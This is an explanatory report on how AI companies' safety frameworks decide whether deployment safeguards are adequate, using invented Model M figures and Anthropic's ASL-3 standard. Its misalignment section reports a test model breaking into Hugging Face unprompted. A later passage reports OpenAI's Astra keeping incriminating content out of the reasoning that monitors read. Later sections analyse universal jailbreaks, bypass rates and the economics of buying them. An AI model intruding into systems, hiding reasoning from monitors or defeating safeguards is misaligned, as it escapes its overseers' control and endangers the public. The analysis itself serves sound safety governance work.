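# Judging when AI safeguards reduce risk enough to permit deployment

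## What is being judged when safeguards are called adequate

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have published rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. Most of these rules, which have names such as "frontier safety framework" or "responsible scaling policy", follow the same design. The company tests a new model for dangerous abilities. If it finds any, it holds the model back until protective measures, called safeguards, have reduced the risk of severe harm far enough. The companies describe "far enough" only in general terms. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the standard as "an acceptable level". Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards for a particular model meet that standard.

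### Frontier models and severe harm

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. It learns from a very large amount of data and can handle many kinds of tasks, from writing software to answering questions about biology. That breadth makes it both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that can find flaws in software helps people exploit them as well as repair them.

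The frameworks deal only with the worst outcomes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refers instead to "catastrophic risk". It gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, but no figures for casualties or economic damage. Two companies that both call a risk acceptable may therefore have measured different things.

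A model could cause severe harm in two main ways. One is misuse, in which a person uses the model to do harm, for example to make a biological weapon they lacked the skill to make without it. The other is misalignment, in which the model itself takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No malicious user was involved, though the damage fell far short of what OpenAI defines as severe harm. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do.

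*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' safety frameworks. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The last is less direct, because the worry is that AI systems could speed up their own development until new dangers appeared faster than people could find and control them.

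### Thresholds and safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. Google sets its thresholds by tracing the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then identifying the minimum set of abilities a model would need to play its part. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" for models that make existing kinds of attack significantly easier and "Critical" for models that open up a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High level, and already during development at the Critical level.

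Developers largely remove a model's safeguards when testing whether it has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, together with the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would try to reach the same abilities. It still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release.

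To prevent misuse, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. They also monitor accounts, ban abusers, and may reserve the riskiest functions for vetted users. To guard against misalignment, developers train the model to stay within its instructions, limit which systems it can reach, and run monitors that can stop it in the middle of a task. They also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could remove the other protections.

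Companies layer safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. A refusal rate or a classifier's accuracy describes only one layer, so an assessor also needs to know how many attackers get through all of them.

### Threshold, adequacy and release

Public argument about a new model often runs three questions together:

- Has the model crossed a capability threshold? This is a question about what the model can do without safeguards.
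- Are the safeguards adequate? This concerns the risk that remains when particular users get access on particular terms.
- Should the company release the model? This is a choice, and it can take in benefits, timing, alternatives and how far the company trusts its own estimates.

OpenAI's written policy separates these steps. An internal committee first reviews a report on the model's capabilities, then judges from a separate report whether the safeguards suffice, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic likewise considers the risk remaining from each threat separately from its "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Google separates the two less clearly. It describes judging whether a measure has reduced risk enough as a matter of proportionality, "balancing safety with innovation". If a company already counts benefits when it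 decides that safeguards are adequate, outsiders cannot tell whether "adequate" means that the company thinks the risk is small or that it thinks the risk is worth taking.

OpenAI's Astra model illustrates all three answers. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI announced that the model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, and planned a release in which only a small group of testers would at first get the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Under OpenAI's rules, a Critical finding raises the demands on the safeguards but does not by itself forbid release. Despite its favorable verdict on the safeguards, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release two days later. Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating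 information out of its written reasoning, which some of OpenAI's monitors read.

A company may also have to act when it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) described this difficulty with biology when explaining a rewrite of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In such cases the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

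A release decision can also apply to more than one model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. In an essay explaining the decision, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends partly on which safeguards developers build, how they test them, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

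### How the promises arose, and why the wording stayed open

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. It required the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind (2024) issued its first framework in May 2024 and described the risks it covered as still beyond the abilities of existing models. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025.

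In May 2025, Anthropic first activated the stricter safeguards it had promised. California, New York and the European Union also moved to require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which made a voluntary practice partly a legal requirement.

The early promises were in some respects more specific than the later ones. In 2023 Anthropic spelled out its first safety levels in detail but left the higher levels "largely undefined", since it could not yet tell which safeguards models several generations away would need. In October 2024 it replaced detailed requirements, such as the share of computing power that testers should spend on drawing out a model's abilities and a sixfold buffer between the current model and a threshold, with general ones. It also replaced its list of particular safeguards with a description of the result they had to achieve. The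 company explained that research kept making its specific methods outdated, and it came to regard a fixed list of controls for future models as "overly rigid".

The other companies kept similar discretion. Google may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific measures, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is young. OpenAI publishes examples of safeguards but says they are not a definitive checklist. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* announced stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The revised framework lists what a report on safeguards should contain and what the committee should weigh, but it leaves the committee to decide what is sufficient.

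One argument for this flexibility is that a model could meet every requirement on an old list and still be dangerous, because attackers had found a method the list's writers never imagined. Another is that a list could delay the release of a harmless model. But an outsider can check whether a company has met a list of requirements, whereas an open-ended standard leaves the company to interpret its own promise when it has a product to sell. Anthropic partly concedes this, noting that developers may differ greatly in their ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate.

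The promises also changed in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It reasoned that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In August, as Constantin reported, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI still judged Astra's safeguards by the standard of "sufficiently minimize".

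### Residual risk and the example of Model M

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Part of it would exist anyway, because people can already attempt severe attacks with other tools, including other companies' models. The added risk is the part that would not exist if the company withheld its model. Google uses a similar idea when it asks whether safeguards have sufficiently reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm" from a proposed release.

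For misuse, a simple formula connects added risk to the strength of the safeguards:

**added risk = added risk without safeguards × bypass share**

The bypass share is the fraction of capable attackers who get harmful help despite all the safeguards. It ranges from 0%, where the release adds no risk from misuse, to 100%, where the safeguards have achieved nothing.

In this invented example, a company wants to release Model M, which has crossed a capability threshold. Without Model M, the chance of a severe event in any one year is 1.0 in 1,000. Releasing the model with no safeguards would add 4.0 in 1,000. The company estimates that its safeguards have a bypass share of 10%, which reduces the addition to 4.0 × 0.10 = 0.4 in 1,000. The company has set itself a limit of 0.5 in 1,000 on the risk the release may add.

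| Situation (illustrative numbers) | Added yearly risk | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model M not released | none | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| Released without safeguards | 4.0 in 1,000 | 5.0 in 1,000 |
| Released with safeguards | 0.4 in 1,000 | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| Most the company would accept | 0.5 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 |

The safeguards are adequate on these figures. The company may still decide against release, for instance because it doubts the estimates or sees little benefit in the product. Its limit is also only one interpretation of "acceptable", and someone with a stricter standard might object that the release raises the yearly risk by 40%.

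Modest errors in the company's estimates could also reverse this result. If an unprotected Model M would add 4.0 in 1,000, the company stays within its limit only while the bypass share is no higher than 12.5%. At 15%, the addition is 0.6 in 1,000 and the safeguards are inadequate. They are also inadequate if the bypass share is 10% but an unprotected Model M would add more than 5.0 in 1,000. The company has to estimate the bypass share from tests of the safeguards and the unprotected addition largely from expert judgment. Errors in the same direction compound, so the addition exceeds the limit if each estimate is 12% too low.

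The formula also assumes that attackers who get past the safeguards are no more dangerous, on average, than those who are stopped. That may be wrong, because people skilled enough to defeat the safeguards may also be the most likely to carry out an attack. If the 10% who get past Model M's safeguards account for 20% of the danger, the added risk is 0.8 in 1,000, twice the company's estimate.

Model M's figures cover only misuse. Misalignment needs a separate calculation because there are no attackers to count when a model takes a harmful action that nobody requested. The chance of harm then depends on how often the model attempts such actions and how often monitors and access limits stop it in time.

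## What "acceptable" and "sufficiently minimized" can mean

Model M's developer may release it only if doing so adds no more than 0.5 in 1,000 to the yearly risk. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic state their standards in words rather than numbers, so a reviewer has to decide what would meet those standards before any test result can count as a pass.

### The current wording

OpenAI requires "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". Its internal committee recommends release once it "is confident" that the safeguards meet this standard. The committee weighs the model's abilities, the ways they could lead to harm, the strength of the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already create.

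For misuse, OpenAI also says a developer could show that every plausible known route to severe harm has at least one of three defenses: users cannot get the dangerous help, monitors catch abusers in time, or the people with access can be trusted. But this explanation is partly circular, because monitoring is good enough if it stops abusers before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". OpenAI also plans to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but its framework doesn't contain any thresholds.

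OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements, also uses "acceptable". It requires the company to hold back a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels until further measures "sufficiently minimize" that risk. OpenAI seems to treat the two phrases as equivalent, but this document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths. When it published the newer document in May, OpenAI (2026) described the older one, which it has since begun to rewrite, as "the foundation" of its approach.

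In version 3.1 of its framework, Google treats a model below every capability threshold as acceptable without further argument. If a model has reached a threshold for misuse, the company considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what similar models are already public and how well protected they are, and how often related harms have happened. Google does not explain how it weighs these factors or what combination would make a risk unacceptable.

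Anthropic has moved furthest from its original wording. Besides promising an acceptable level of risk, it originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the demanding standard is now among the recommendations. For known types of biological and chemical weapons, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

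Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation but does not guarantee it. It plans to keep its existing protections or stronger ones, and to explain in regular risk reports whether the benefits justify the risks. It commits to more in two situations. If it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release until it has one. If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their risk reduction. Four revisions since February, most recently version 3.4 of July 8, have changed thresholds and reporting rules but not this standard.

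"Strong" and "significantly" are also undefined. In its main claims about misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes expected harm as "low" or a hidden problem as "very unlikely".

### Five readings applied to Model M

"Acceptable" and "sufficiently minimized" are vague enough to allow at least five readings. To compare them using illustrative numbers, suppose that a severe event would kill 10,000 people and that Model M would speed up medical research enough to prevent 20 deaths a year. Suppose also that the developer could add identity checks for users of the model's advanced biology functions. The checks would cost $5 million a year and cut the bypass share from 10% to 5%, which would halve the added risk to 0.2 in 1,000.

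| What "acceptable" means | Verdict on Model M without identity checks |
|---|---|
| Added risk is below a fixed limit | Passes: 0.4 against 0.5 in 1,000 |
| No meaningful increase over the existing baseline | Arguably fails: a 40% rise |
| Risk is as low as reasonably practicable | Fails: a cheap measure would halve the addition |
| Benefits outweigh risks | Passes: 20 deaths prevented against 4 expected |
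| All prescribed measures are in place | Passes, unless the list includes identity checks |

### A fixed numerical limit

A company that publishes its risk limit before testing cannot change it unnoticed once a product is ready. Outsiders can check the calculations, and the limit stays the same however badly competitors behave.

Even if the limit stays fixed, the risk estimate can change, because AI-enabled catastrophes have no track record from which to calculate a frequency. If the experts behind Model M's figure of 4.0 in 1,000 revise it to 3.0, the developer can tolerate a bypass share of almost 17% instead of 12.5% under the same limit. A precise limit can therefore make the risk seem better understood than it is. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of some harms under its governance framework, but it has not stated there what probability it would accept.

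A limit for each release also does not cap the total risk. Five companies that each add a risk of 0.4 in 1,000 could together add as much as 2 in 1,000, or less if the same attackers would succeed with any of the models.

### No meaningful increase over the baseline

The argument for comparing a release with the existing baseline is that a company should be responsible for what its decision changes. If attackers can already get equivalent help from a public model, withholding another one doesn't protect anyone. Google says that where other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It also notes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

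But the test becomes more lenient as the world becomes more dangerous. Model M's added risk of 0.4 in 1,000 is a 40% increase when the baseline is 1.0 in 1,000, but only 4% when the baseline is 10 in 1,000. Small increases also accumulate. If ten releases in a row each raise the current risk by 10%, a baseline of 1.0 in 1,000 grows to 2.6, even though no company would call its own increase meaningful.

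One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. OpenAI does this for its biological capability threshold by comparing the help a model provides with the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its thresholds. However, when OpenAI's committee judges safeguards, it looks at the models other companies have released since, so the baseline changes over time.

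Whether Model M fails is arguable because nobody has said how large an increase must be to count as meaningful. Its developer could reply that a rise from 1.0 to 1.4 in 1,000 is small in absolute terms.

### When a rival releases a less protected model

OpenAI has a specific rule for a baseline that a competitor has raised. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It sets three conditions:

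- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

One objection is that this clause invites a race to the bottom. If every company had one, a single careless release would give all the others permission to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI responds by promising to remain more protective than the rival. That keeps OpenAI from becoming the weakest developer, but its safeguards could still drop from far above the weakest developer's to just above them. The main limit on such a drop is the requirement that overall risk should not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI itself judges whether that requirement is met.

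This judgment can be difficult. Suppose Model M's developer lets the share of capable attackers who can bypass its safeguards rise from 10% to 50%, while a rival's comparable model lets 60% through. Model M is still better protected. If everyone who can defeat its safeguards can also defeat the rival's, the change adds no risk, since those attackers could already get help from the rival's model. But if the two sets of safeguards fail independently, the share who get help from at least one model rises from 64% to 80%, and the total yearly risk rises from about 3.6 to 4.2 in 1,000. To apply its clause, a company would need to know how far its model's weaknesses overlap with those of a competitor's model.

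In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic who tracks AI companies' safety practices nevertheless thought the clause was good on balance. The critic did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but preferred a public promise to none and thought the clause might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. A gap remains because the committee already considers rivals' models in its ordinary assessments, and could allow for them there without announcing that it had lowered a requirement.

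Anthropic handles the same problem through disclosure and approval. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a comparison with competitors, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. If the comparison is a major part of the decision, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise in these cases to keep its safeguards stronger than the weaker rival's.

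### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law starts instead from what more the operator could do to reduce risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, set out its approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which sorts risks into three bands by an individual's yearly chance of death.

| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | Consequence |
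|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE does not usually require further action |

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine. An operator must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A precaution is therefore still compulsory if the burden only somewhat outweighs the benefit. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no fixed ratio for "grossly". At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the suggested ratios of cost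 to benefit ran from about 2 for low risks to the public up to 10 for high ones.

Identity checks on Model M would prevent two expected deaths a year, since 0.2 in 1,000 times 10,000 is 2. The checks cost $5 million. If the developer values preventing a death at $10 million, they are worth $20 million a year, so Model M fails without them even on an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. With a multiple of 10, the developer would have to introduce them at any cost up to $200 million.

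This verdict is also less sensitive to bad estimates than the verdict under the fixed limit. The checks would be worth their cost unless the experts' figure of 4.0 in 1,000 was more than four times too high. But a test of practicability works only if someone knows what further measures exist and fairly estimates their expense and their burden on legitimate users, such as a biologist who cannot get an answer. And if no practicable improvement exists, the test permits even a very dangerous model unless there is also an upper limit on risk.

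The HSE bands set such a limit, but they are hard to apply to AI. If Model M's severe event would occur in a country of 50 million people, the release adds a 1 in 12.5 million yearly risk of death for each resident, which falls in the broadly acceptable band. Under a separate HSE guideline, an accident that kills 50 or more people at once is intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. Model M adds a 1 in 2,500 chance of something far worse. HSE wrote that guideline for single industrial sites, so it does not settle whether the risk from a model with users everywhere is tolerable. Still, a developer that used only the individual bands would accept the risk of almost any rare catastrophe.

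"Sufficiently minimize" is the closest of the companies' phrases to this reading, because "minimize" suggests reducing risk until further reductions are impracticable, though "sufficiently" allows a company to stop earlier. Google's principle of proportionality also compares effort with risk, but it lacks the deliberate bias toward safety that "gross disproportion" creates.

### Benefits that outweigh the risks

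A model may prevent more harm than it causes, and a company that considers only the danger could withhold a product that would save lives. Anthropic's risk-benefit determination allows for this argument. Google's rule on protecting model weights does too, since Google may accept the risk if the benefits of releasing the weights for anyone to download outweigh it.

Model M passes easily because it prevents 20 deaths and is expected to cause 4. But it would keep passing until its bypass share reached 50%, so a sufficiently useful product could pass with very weak safeguards. Comparing all the options, not just release and no release, partly solves this problem. If identity checks do not deter researchers, Model M with the checks has the same medical benefits and only 2 expected deaths, so a proper weighing would favor adding them.

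The test still has other weaknesses. The company estimates the benefits of its own product and can always describe them as enormous. The people who benefit may not be the people who would die. Delay also complicates the calculation, because waiting three months for better safeguards means losing only three months of benefits.

### All prescribed measures in place

A checklist needs no estimate of probability. A reviewer can confirm that a classifier is running or that employees need approval to copy the weights, and a manager facing a launch deadline cannot argue their way around the list. Anthropic gave up detailed lists for future models, but its current plan for known types of biological and chemical weapons still resembles one. The plan includes classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, access controls, red-teaming, payments to people who report flaws, and several security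 measures.

Lists of required safeguards go out of date, and even a current list records that a safeguard exists more reliably than how well it works. Suppose the list for Model M consists of refusal training, classifiers, account monitoring and protection of the weights. The model passes with a bypass share of 10%, and would also pass at 30%. If identity checks were added to the list, the model would fail even though its risk hadn't changed, so whoever writes the list in effect makes the decision. Anthropic's requirement on classifiers partly avoids this problem by setting a performance standard, but that standard is based on a comparison with an older product, not on the danger of the newer model.

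### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap between the estimated risk and the limit, left to allow for error in the estimate. Model M's margin is 0.1 in 1,000, a fifth of its limit. If its developer thinks the true risk could be twice the estimate, that margin is too small. The estimate would have to be 0.25 in 1,000 or lower, which means a bypass share of no more than 6.25%. Model M met the numerical limit without this larger margin, but would now need identity checks to pass.

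OpenAI promises in its governance framework to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a remaining risk. As an example, it says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It determined that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but found the judgment more subjective than it liked, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

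Both precautions guard against underestimating what a model can do, but they don't determine how much margin a company should leave in case its safeguards are weaker than they looked in testing. OpenAI doesn't say how large its margins are, and it could hardly set one for residual risk without first defining the acceptable level.

### Does "sufficiently" have any content?

AI Lab Watch argued that OpenAI's requirement to sufficiently minimize risk "doesn't really say anything", because it would be right for a model at any level of danger and so doesn't specify what a particular level requires. It also made the more practical complaint that OpenAI does not state how much assurance is enough. OpenAI lists kinds of evidence, such as red-teaming results and the record of earlier models, but not how strong that evidence has to be.

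The charge is slightly too strong, because OpenAI's framework does oblige the company to identify the routes to severe harm, match safeguards to each one, measure how well they work and disclose notable limitations to its committee. A release with no safeguard on a known route would break the policy on any reading. But once every route has some protection, an outsider cannot use the policy's wording to show that the protection is too weak, and most serious disagreements are likely to be about whether it is.

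A company could make its standard more specific without committing to a probability. AI Lab Watch suggested that OpenAI name the attackers it intends to withstand and those it does not. Anthropic's recommendations partly do this. They refer to individuals and relatively small teams for known weapons, and for new kinds of weapons they call for safeguards that even well-resourced groups are unlikely to defeat reliably. A reviewer can test safeguards against these attackers by recruiting people with comparable skills and resources, but "reliably" and the "persistent" in "robust to persistent attempts" still need numbers.

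## What "robust to persistent attempts" requires

The phrase "robust to persistent attempts" comes from the ASL-3 Deployment Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) in an earlier Anthropic policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The standard applied to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy did not quantify "persistent", yet in May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether the safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 met the standard.

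### The seven criteria

Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria to claim that a model met the standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) matches each criterion to the measures protecting Claude Opus 4.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | Main measures for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | It has sufficiently mapped the threats and the ways an attacker could misuse the model | Consultation with biosecurity experts |
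| Defense in depth | Later layers catch attempts that get past earlier ones | Classifiers that block in real time, slower monitoring, rewards for reported flaws |
| Red-teaming (trying to defeat the safeguards) | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Tests during research and before release |
| Rapid remediation | It finds and repairs failures before they meaningfully help attackers | Retraining classifiers on reported attacks |
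| Monitoring | It has stated in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range | Monitoring of use, and searches of public forums and black markets |
| Trusted users | Other controls give equal assurance where it relaxes the safeguards | Vetting and continued monitoring |
| Third-party environments | The model meets the criteria on partners' platforms too | The same classifiers and access rules everywhere |

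The criteria divide one judgment into several smaller ones, but they still use words such as "sufficiently" and "highly unlikely". Red-teaming comes closest to a test that a model could fail, but Anthropic declined to fix the number of hours, the testers' level of access or a pass mark, because the right pass mark would depend on how well it could monitor and repair the system. This is reasonable because a flaw matters less if the company will notice it within a day, but it also means the company could make up for a poor test result by promising fast repairs.

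### Why Anthropic activated the safeguards early

Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold. The model's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold but had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to protect its next frontier model whether or not it had shown that the safeguards were needed. It wanted them ready before they were required, and it expected to find faults that it could fix only with practice.

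Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. This uncertainty was enough to treat Opus 4 as over the threshold, because the policy required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed it unless Anthropic could show that the model was sufficiently below. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which made more modest gains, under the less demanding ASL-2 standard.

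The rule exists because wrongly omitting safeguards could do more harm than adding them unnecessarily. Unnecessary safeguards block some legitimate questions and use extra computing power, but Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. If the company had wrongly left them off, it could not have taken back any help the model had already given.

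### How Anthropic made the phrase testable

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interpreted the phrase as a duty to identify the most likely ways a model could help individuals build and use such weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in their way. It set no numerical target for risk because there were no real-world statistics to base one on. It counted only the harm that AI added beyond what attackers could do with the tools of 2023.

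Anthropic acknowledged that others might read the promise more strictly, as a duty to guard against every path to harm or to stop every attack. It rejected both readings as out of proportion to their benefits, and pointed out that the policy provides for monitoring and repair on the assumption that some defenses will fail. Requiring perfect defenses would also have ruled out releasing any model above the threshold, since no AI system on the market has them, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Still, "significant obstacles" is weaker than "robust", and Anthropic chose the phrase in the same month that it released the model.

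The attacker Anthropic had in mind has some technical training but is not an expert. This person wants to make one of the weapons that the classifiers cover and needs accurate answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Getting those answers requires a jailbreak, a way to make a model answer despite its safeguards. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, and especially on those that largely preserve the quality of the answers.

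A jailbreak that works for only one question would leave this attacker with most of the work. For example, someone who needs 40 answers from Model M and must spend three hours defeating the safeguards for each would spend 120 hours in total. A universal jailbreak would remove most of that effort, and a skilled person who publishes one saves everyone else the same effort. When Anthropic first made its promise, almost anyone could find and use universal jailbreaks on AI models, and Anthropic regarded ending that situation as the main purpose of the standard.

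Anthropic's report covers seven ways an attacker could get sustained help. The company judged the most likely to be using a publicly known universal jailbreak. It considered the other six unlikely: discovering a universal jailbreak, getting one privately, exploiting an exemption for trusted users, stealing the model's weights, using a copy that another thief had spread, and getting significant help without doing any of these things.

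For the main route, Anthropic forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten, which outsiders could in principle check. If they were available far more often, Anthropic would consider costlier defenses. It promised to investigate any important change and take corrective action within 30 days, but it did not say on how many days such jailbreaks would have to be available before the safeguards were no longer adequate.

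Anthropic also accepted weaker protection against attackers who needed only a little help, and against approaches to weapons that it had not focused on. The threshold covered four kinds of weapons, but the new classifiers at first covered only biological ones.

Excluding brief help is the most debatable of these choices. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that sustained help probably raises risk more, but argues that an attacker might be stuck on a single step that one conversation could resolve. Anthropic's own description of the threat gives this some support, because its experts said making such weapons often involves one or more bottlenecks. But the same experts thought most of the danger came from long projects with repeated requests for help. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how likely the shorter route was.

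### Hours, skill, money and accounts

Hours spent are the easiest measure of persistence, but a poor one on their own. In a public challenge against earlier classifiers, four people got answers to all eight test questions, and Anthropic estimated that they needed 50 hours on average. That is little more than a working week, and the attacker in Anthropic's threat model is prepared to spend weeks or months, so those classifiers would not have been robust if persistence meant only time.

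Anthropic's case depends more on skill. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, only these four finished, and they had feedback from a grader on the quality of their answers. A novice working alone might not recognize a wrong answer. However, the challenge concerned chemical weapons, not biological ones, and the classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and less likely to block harmless requests than those in the challenge, so they may have been easier to defeat.

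The result also depends on who does the testing. thezvi observes that the UK government's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and that even its testers may be well short of what is possible. Safeguards that withstand a company's usual testers therefore provide evidence only that they can withstand attackers of similar ability.

An attacker who doesn't know how to make a jailbreak could buy one by offering more than the developer pays for reports. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. If finding one takes 50 hours, the top reward comes to $520 an hour, which gives skilled people a reason to report what they find instead of selling it. Anthropic thought such a sale unlikely because the seller would have to find the jailbreak well before anyone else did and sell it only to people who would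 not report it. It planned to watch for signs that jailbreaks were worth more than its rewards.

The number of accounts matters because a ban ends an attempt only if the attacker cannot switch to another account. Anthropic's public report makes no assumption about that number. A persistent attacker also does not have to be a heavy user, since 60 questions over three months is about five a week.

None of these measures alone captures Anthropic's interpretation. In its threat model, the attacker needs lasting access to good answers. An attacker who tries for months and gets one day of useful help has been persistent, but has not obtained the kind of help the standard was mainly meant to prevent.

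### Whether quick repair counts

If the danger comes from lasting access, closing a gap quickly is part of robustness. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks and tested it against later ones, the attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. The company could build a new classifier in under an hour and evaluate it in one or two more, though putting it into service could take days. It expected many repairs to take 1 to 10 days, and deeper flaws to take weeks or months. The retrained classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in one advanced biology set, up from 17.9%.

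Anthropic's forecast of open days combines how quickly jailbreaks are fixed with how often new ones are found. One open day in ten could mean that a new public jailbreak appears every 10 days and takes one day to fix, or that one appears every 100 days and takes 10 days to fix.

Suppose Model M's developer makes the same forecast as Anthropic and, for simplicity, treats the share of open days as the bypass share. That forecast is consistent with either one open day in ten or one in five. At one in ten, the release adds 0.4 in 1,000 to the yearly risk and stays within the limit of 0.5, but at one in five it adds 0.8 and exceeds the limit.

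The simplification also favors the developer, because attackers can wait. If the safeguards can be bypassed one day in ten, someone who needs 30 days of help could get it over 300 days, and someone who needs a single day would usually get it within a few weeks. If most attackers are that patient, the safeguards mainly delay them, and the true bypass share could be far above 10%.

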